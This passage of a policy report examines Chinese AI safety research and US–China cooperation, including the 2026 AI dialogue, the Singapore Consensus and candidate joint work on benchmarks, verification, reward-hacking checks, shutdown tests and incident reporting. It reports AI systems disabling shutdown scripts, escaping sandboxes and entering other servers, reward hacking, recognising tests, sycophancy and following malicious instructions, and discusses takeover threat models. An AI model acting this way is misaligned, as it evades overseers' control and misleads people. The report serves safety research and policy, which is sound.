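The best evidence for this reading is what Chinese companies can be punished for. Lee argues that developers worry less about future dangerous capabilities than about breaking today's rules, especially on politically sensitive content. Chen put political security first, and CAICT says Chinese tests focus on domestic law and values. China Media Project concludes that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

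Chinese research on AI safety is not all about controlling political speech. Tsinghua's work on feasible regions and East China Normal University's proofs have nothing to do with it. Fang's four rules may be the clearest example, since none of them mentions content even though he made his name in censorship.

For the most part, the Chinese state still backs content rules with penalties and leaves loss of control over AI to guidance. The reading therefore fits chatbot regulation well, but it is a poor account of Chinese safety research and the official documents of 2026.

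### Are the two sides converging?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that closely resemble those AI developers from several countries had made in Seoul that year. AI Frontiers cites Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who saw Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests as moving closer to British and American ones in subjects and methods. Chinese readers also follow the Western debate. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how an influential WeChat account faithfully summarised Amodei's long essay on AI risk the day after he published it in January 2026.

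The commitments are weaker evidence than the tests. DeepSeek did not join when Chinese companies renewed them in 2025, and according to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance was also uneven elsewhere. The Chinese government wants the use of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which gives officials a strong reason to favour speed.

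Much of the evidence for convergence also comes from a small group of people and organisations. Concordia AI helped write both the Peking University survey and the Shanghai framework. In November 2025, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference that warned of risks to human survival. But official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

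Chinese and Western technical researchers were never far apart, so "convergence" may be the wrong word for them. CUP improved on an American algorithm, Safety-Gymnasium extended OpenAI's Safety Gym, and BeaverTails used questions from Anthropic. The real change has been among Chinese officials, who have taken up concerns that these researchers already shared with Western colleagues. Neither Chinese officials nor the American government have taken up the idea of slowing AI development.

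Chinese and Western expectations may still differ in an important way. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. They do pay attention to self-improvement, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". But a company that expects such a model to level off near human ability has less reason to worry about losing control of it.

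### Do the same words hide different aims?

Lee sees the American debate as one between safety and speed, and the Chinese debate as one between control and speed. When Xi calls for human control, Lee asks whose control he means. Control does not guarantee safety, because a system can obey its operators perfectly and still be dangerous to everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Western study, lists takeover by the people who control a superintelligence as a danger alongside takeover by the AI itself. A party that never lost control of its AI would avoid a takeover by the AI, but would still be well placed to use the AI to take over.

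On the Chinese side, *Qiushi*'s website contrasts a Western focus on individual rights with a view, which it attributes to developing countries, that unites individual and public interests. Such differences in values can determine whether a model passes a test. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown could do well on a Chinese content test and badly on a Western test of honesty.

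But "the West" has no single aim either, since fairness researchers, Anthropic and the White House disagree with each other. Lee's contrast also fits governments better than engineers. People with opposed aims can need the same technical property. For example, a Party official, a Californian company and a hospital would all want a model to stop when its operator tells it to, whatever they were using it for.

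This reading is therefore most convincing where someone has to define harm or decide who may give the orders. It is much less convincing for braking distances or shutdown commands, because researchers in Beijing and London can check whether a model disabled its shutdown script without agreeing on what it should say about the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

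## Technical work that China and other countries can share

Researchers in Beijing and London have to agree on the details of a shutdown test before they can both run it. Since 2023, scientists and officials have created several forums where researchers can reach such agreements, but these have produced more joint statements than joint experiments.

### Scientists, institutes and reports

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, began in Britain in October 2023. The meetings have no official status, so participants can explore ideas without committing their governments. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that participants at the 2024 Venice meeting named research on verifying claims about AI systems as a possible area of cooperation.

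The China AI Safety and Development Association introduced itself abroad in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit. Its members remain separate institutions, so a British institute that wants a joint experiment still has to find a member willing to do the work.

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and how well safeguards work. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, took part in the interim version of May 2024, and the second full edition came out in February 2026. The report gives China and other countries a common summary of the evidence but does not set a research programme.

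Singapore has tried to supply one. In May 2026 it held its second scientific exchange on AI safety, and in July the organisers published the results, Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Three of the priorities are close to the subjects of safe reinforcement learning:

- *Specification* means defining what a system is for. One priority is to prevent and measure *sycophancy*, in which a model confirms a user's harmful beliefs. A reward learned from users' approval can encourage this, because people often like to hear that they are right.
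- *Verification* means checking whether the system works as specified. The term covers more than proof here, since it includes attacking several agents together to see how they fail.
- *Loss of control* has become more urgent because developers now use AI to oversee other AI, even in safety tests. Casper and Mindermann call for tests that still work when a model recognises them, and for ways to check oversight that people have handed to machines.

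A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including interruptibility and "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Fang Binxing's rule that an agent may not widen its own permissions serves the same purpose.

Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese institutions: Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University, Zhou Bowen from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Andrew Yao from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Brian Tse from Concordia AI. Other contributors came from CAICT, Fudan and Zhejiang universities, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI. Zhou heads TC260's AI safety working group, so he is well placed to carry ideas from Singapore into Chinese standards.

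However, the list includes nobody from Peking University, East China Normal University or the Institute of Software, where many of the Chinese methods for cost limits and proofs were developed. It also includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. The priorities don't commit anyone to funding or carrying out the research.

### The two governments

The American and Chinese governments have worked together less on AI than their scientists have. The two governments held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their leaders agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, as Bucknall and colleagues recount.

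In September 2026 AI became part of the trade talks between China and the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement during talks in the United States. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

Xi Jinping's state visit followed within days. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

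*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, connects the channel with an incident that CNN revealed on 18 September. An American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off to intercept the ship when a senior analyst rejected the report. The essay infers the connection from the dates, and neither government has linked the incident to the channel.

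On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent described one result on AI, an agreement that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, also mentions "minimum guardrails", which may refer to the same agreement.

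There appears to be no public account of a separate session of the dialogue in November, or of any exchange of testing methods, though officials may have met without announcing it. In an opinion article for Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the next round as due that month. The known result is a principle about military decisions, which goes further than the nuclear agreement of 2024 but includes no new method for testing models.

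The setting was unfavourable. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

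### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most useful criteria for choosing joint projects. They ask whether a project could do any of four things:

- *Advance AI in general.* RLHF, for example, made language models safer but also more capable.
- *Help a rival catch up.* The country that is behind may gain more from the same results.
- *Reveal secrets outside AI.* A realistic test of cyberattacks on a power grid requires knowledge of that grid.
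- *Create an opening for sabotage.* A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software.

The researchers conclude that verification methods and agreed procedures are easier to work on together than shared infrastructure and evaluations. They ranked these areas only by the dangers of cooperation and left the benefits for later research. All of them listed Western affiliations, and a Chinese ministry might rank the areas differently.

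They also usefully distinguish *coordination*, in which each side pursues an agreed goal separately, from *collaboration*, in which the sides do the work together. For example, laboratories in Beijing and London could coordinate by running the same shutdown test on their own computers, and neither would need access to the other's models.

### Benchmarks for learning under a cost limit

Peking University has published Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, and American researchers use its BeaverTails data. The results are still hard to compare because each team tested its own method under its own conditions.

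A joint benchmark could set common cost limits and a fixed number of training runs, and an outside laboratory could run every algorithm. Chinese groups would get independent confirmation of their results, and foreign groups would learn which of the Chinese methods are worth adopting.

For simulated robots, this would reveal almost nothing, since the tasks are invented and much of the code is public. Bucknall and colleagues also see limited risk in building benchmarks together, although they warn that developers may work towards the score. A robot could learn to do well in a benchmark's 20 rooms and still fail in a room it hasn't seen. The organisers could reduce this problem by keeping some rooms secret.

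Data on harmful text is easier to misuse. Someone could use the labelled answers in BeaverTails to train a model to give harmful answers. Those answers have been downloadable since 2023, but a joint project could leave out any new answers that contain working instructions for weapons.

Robot benchmarks are therefore the easiest of the five candidates to start with. Their value is modest, because a better ranking on simulated tasks would not show that a robot with a camera is safe in a real kitchen.

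### Verification tools

Chinese and foreign verification researchers already test each other's tools, as the experiments with Verisig 2.0 and BBReach showed.

Barrier certificates suit partners who don't trust each other. An engineer in Berlin can check the three conditions for the certificate x² − 2.25 without knowing how a laboratory in Shanghai found it. If the shared checking program might contain a backdoor, the engineer can write a new one. Bucknall and colleagues similarly recommend developing joint verification software openly and rewarding people who find flaws in it.

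The engineer in Berlin does need the equation that describes how the robot moves. For a commercial car, this equation would contain details of the steering and brakes that the manufacturer wants to keep secret. A counterexample from a failed proof can be even more sensitive, because it describes a situation in which the machine may hit someone. Researchers can publish counterexamples for simulated systems, but they should inform the manufacturer before publishing one for a car on the road.

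Bucknall and colleagues also use "verification" to mean checking claims between governments, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Inspectors who check this in a data centre might also learn about its security. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by allowing observation flights only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI agreement could limit what inspectors measure in the same way. But somebody would have to design the measuring equipment, and joint work on chips looks unlikely while the United States restricts their sale to China.

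Judged by the four risks, the best candidates for sharing are tools for proving that small controllers are safe. These tools would help carmakers and robot makers in both countries, but would do little for the safety of the models that worry governments most, because Bucknall and colleagues consider existing formal methods inadequate for language models and for complex agents that interact with people.

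### Checks for reward hacking

Work on reward hacking is a difficult case for sharing under the criteria of Bucknall and colleagues, though they do not discuss it. When a developer removes a leaked answer from a training environment, the agent can no longer earn a reward by copying it. Training then reinforces only real repairs, which makes the agent a better programmer. A country that receives a large set of clean environments therefore gets a model that is both safer and more capable.

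Xiaomi and DeepSeek already publish some of their findings. American and Chinese companies face the same problem and could save effort by sharing solutions.

Developers in China and other countries could share checks for training environments without sharing the environments themselves. To check for leaks, a program can search a project's version history for lines that match the published fix. If it finds them, an agent training in that environment could find them too. The program contains no training tasks, so sharing it doesn't reveal what a company is training its models to do. Each developer could run it privately and report only how many environments failed.

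Unrepaired flaws need more care, because a description of how an agent escaped from one sandbox could help an attacker escape from another that uses the same software. Security researchers usually give the software's maker time to fix such a flaw before they publish it, and AI laboratories could do the same. With that delay, leak checks and repaired cases are good candidates for sharing. Governments that want to stay ahead have reason to withhold complete training environments.

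### Shared evaluations

Much of the software for testing models is open source. Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect, the British institute's program, and Singapore offers a similar one called Project Moonshot. Using the same software makes results easier to compare and repeat. Testers also need colleagues who know other languages and cultures, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Chinese.

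The content of some tests is much more sensitive. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance to find out how dangerous it could be, and the techniques they use can also improve products. Bucknall and colleagues note that the instruction to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks and that developers later built it into some reasoning models. A test of cyberattack skill also gives a rival a score to aim for, and may reveal which defences the testers consider weak.

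Tests of shutdown behaviour carry less of this risk because a high score means a model obeys people, not that it can attack anyone. The two countries also need these tests equally, as Fangcun's results for DeepSeek's model and the July escape of OpenAI's models showed.

The laboratories would have to agree on the number of runs as well as the scenario. Otherwise one side might declare a model safe and the other unsafe because of luck. If a model disables its shutdown software 2% of the time, a laboratory that runs the test 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no failure. With 200 runs, that chance falls below 2%.

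Publishing every question would weaken the tests, because the questions might end up in training data and models might learn to recognise them. Laboratories can publish the procedure and keep the exact scenarios private. Joint testing on a company's unreleased model is harder to recommend, because it gives outsiders privileged access to a valuable system. A good first step would therefore be shared evaluations of shutdown and deception that each country runs on its own models.

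### Incident reporting

Public databases of AI incidents, including one run by the OECD, depend on news reports. A company or government may know of serious cases that never reach the press. The channel agreed in September could carry warnings about these cases.

When OpenAI's models escaped in July, they entered an American company's servers. If they had entered a Chinese company's servers, officials in Beijing might have mistaken this for an attack by the American government. A quick message could have explained what the models were and how to stop them. American officials would want the same kind of message if a Chinese model reached American servers, so both countries could gain from sharing this information.

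A channel for China and the United States to report AI events to each other is of little use until both sides know when to use it. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists questions for the November round: which events to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if a side fails to report. It also proposes common risk grades, so that both sides mean the same thing by "major risk". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

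If "incident" means only that a model has escaped, the definition would exclude the false report about the cargo ship, which nearly led to a military operation. But if it includes every serious error, officials could receive so many messages that they overlook the urgent one. Huxiu's essay also identifies a dispute over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security.

Reports can reveal that a secret model exists or that a defence has failed. A government might also send a false alarm to see how the other responds. A short first message would limit both problems. It could give the time, the type of system, whether the system is still running and which computers it has reached. It could leave out the technical flaw until someone has fixed it. Exchanging such messages requires no joint research and little trust, so it deserves government attention before the other four candidates.

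Abiri points out that such a channel works only after something has gone wrong, and wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues more simply that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first crisis.

### Drones, defence universities and research rules

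No change to the mathematics of safe reinforcement learning would make it useful only to civilians. A method that keeps a delivery robot off the pavement can also help a military drone avoid a hillside. The Tsinghua group's simulated drone had to stay between two heights, and a drone that flies low to avoid radar has to solve a similar problem. Several robots that share a cost limit are similar in some ways to a drone swarm.

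This objection applies more to some kinds of joint work than to others. Both countries' armed forces can already read the published papers, so a common simulated benchmark would give them little they lack. Unpublished flight data, or help fitting a controller to real hardware, could give them much more. Joint projects on learned control should therefore use public simulators and ordinary civilian machines.

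Some of the expertise is in military institutions. The National University of Defense Technology, whose researchers helped write the review of the trustworthy-software programme, belongs to the Chinese armed forces, and the United States put it on an export-control list in 2015. Work from civilian universities can also reach the military. In *Red Lines*, a June report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) describes a national strategy to remove barriers between civilian and military research. Remler acknowledges that practical obstacles slow this transfer but argues that Chinese companies cannot refuse when the party asks.

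According to Bucknall and colleagues, researchers working with foreign partners also typically have to check names against sanctions lists, consider links to the military and look up controlled items such as encryption software. These checks concern the partner and the general subject, and few address risks specific to AI. A university may therefore reject a harmless robot benchmark because of a partner's address, yet approve a sensitive testing method from a partner with no military links.

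Despite such rules, researchers in China and the United States write more AI papers together than researchers in any other pair of countries. China has been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of these papers have no foreign co-author.

### Red Lines and the case for cooperation

Remler regards advanced Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to the United States. The report examines seven developers and three dangers: military and cyber capabilities, censorship and espionage, and economic dependence. Remler says that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, and argues that China's AI rules are "not about safety in the Western sense" but a means of political control.

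The evidence on malicious instructions is a good reason to test Chinese models carefully. The claim about Chinese rules is less convincing. Remler cites the second version of TC260's framework for its concern with social order, but the same document has a principle on preventing loss of control, and the two aims are compatible.

People can favour cooperation and still acknowledge the rivalry. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident. A test for shutdown failures could also meet these two conditions of revealing nothing sensitive and making both countries safer, unlike a test for skill in cyberattacks.

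The Singapore Consensus, which appeared a month after *Red Lines*, claims more broadly that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of the results often puts participants at little or no competitive disadvantage. This is too optimistic for reward hacking, because repairing the environment also produces a stronger model. The Consensus also cites Bucknall and colleagues on the mutual interest in such research, and five people, including Bengio, worked on both documents, so the two are not independent judgements.

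Remler's six recommendations concern American agencies and their allies, and none proposes joint research with China. They include a classified programme of adversarial tests and monthly meetings with allied governments. Remler also wants the Commerce Department to publish its security assessments of advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours of their release. This could help both sides without any cooperation, because DeepSeek's engineers could also read the assessments and fix the faults they describe.
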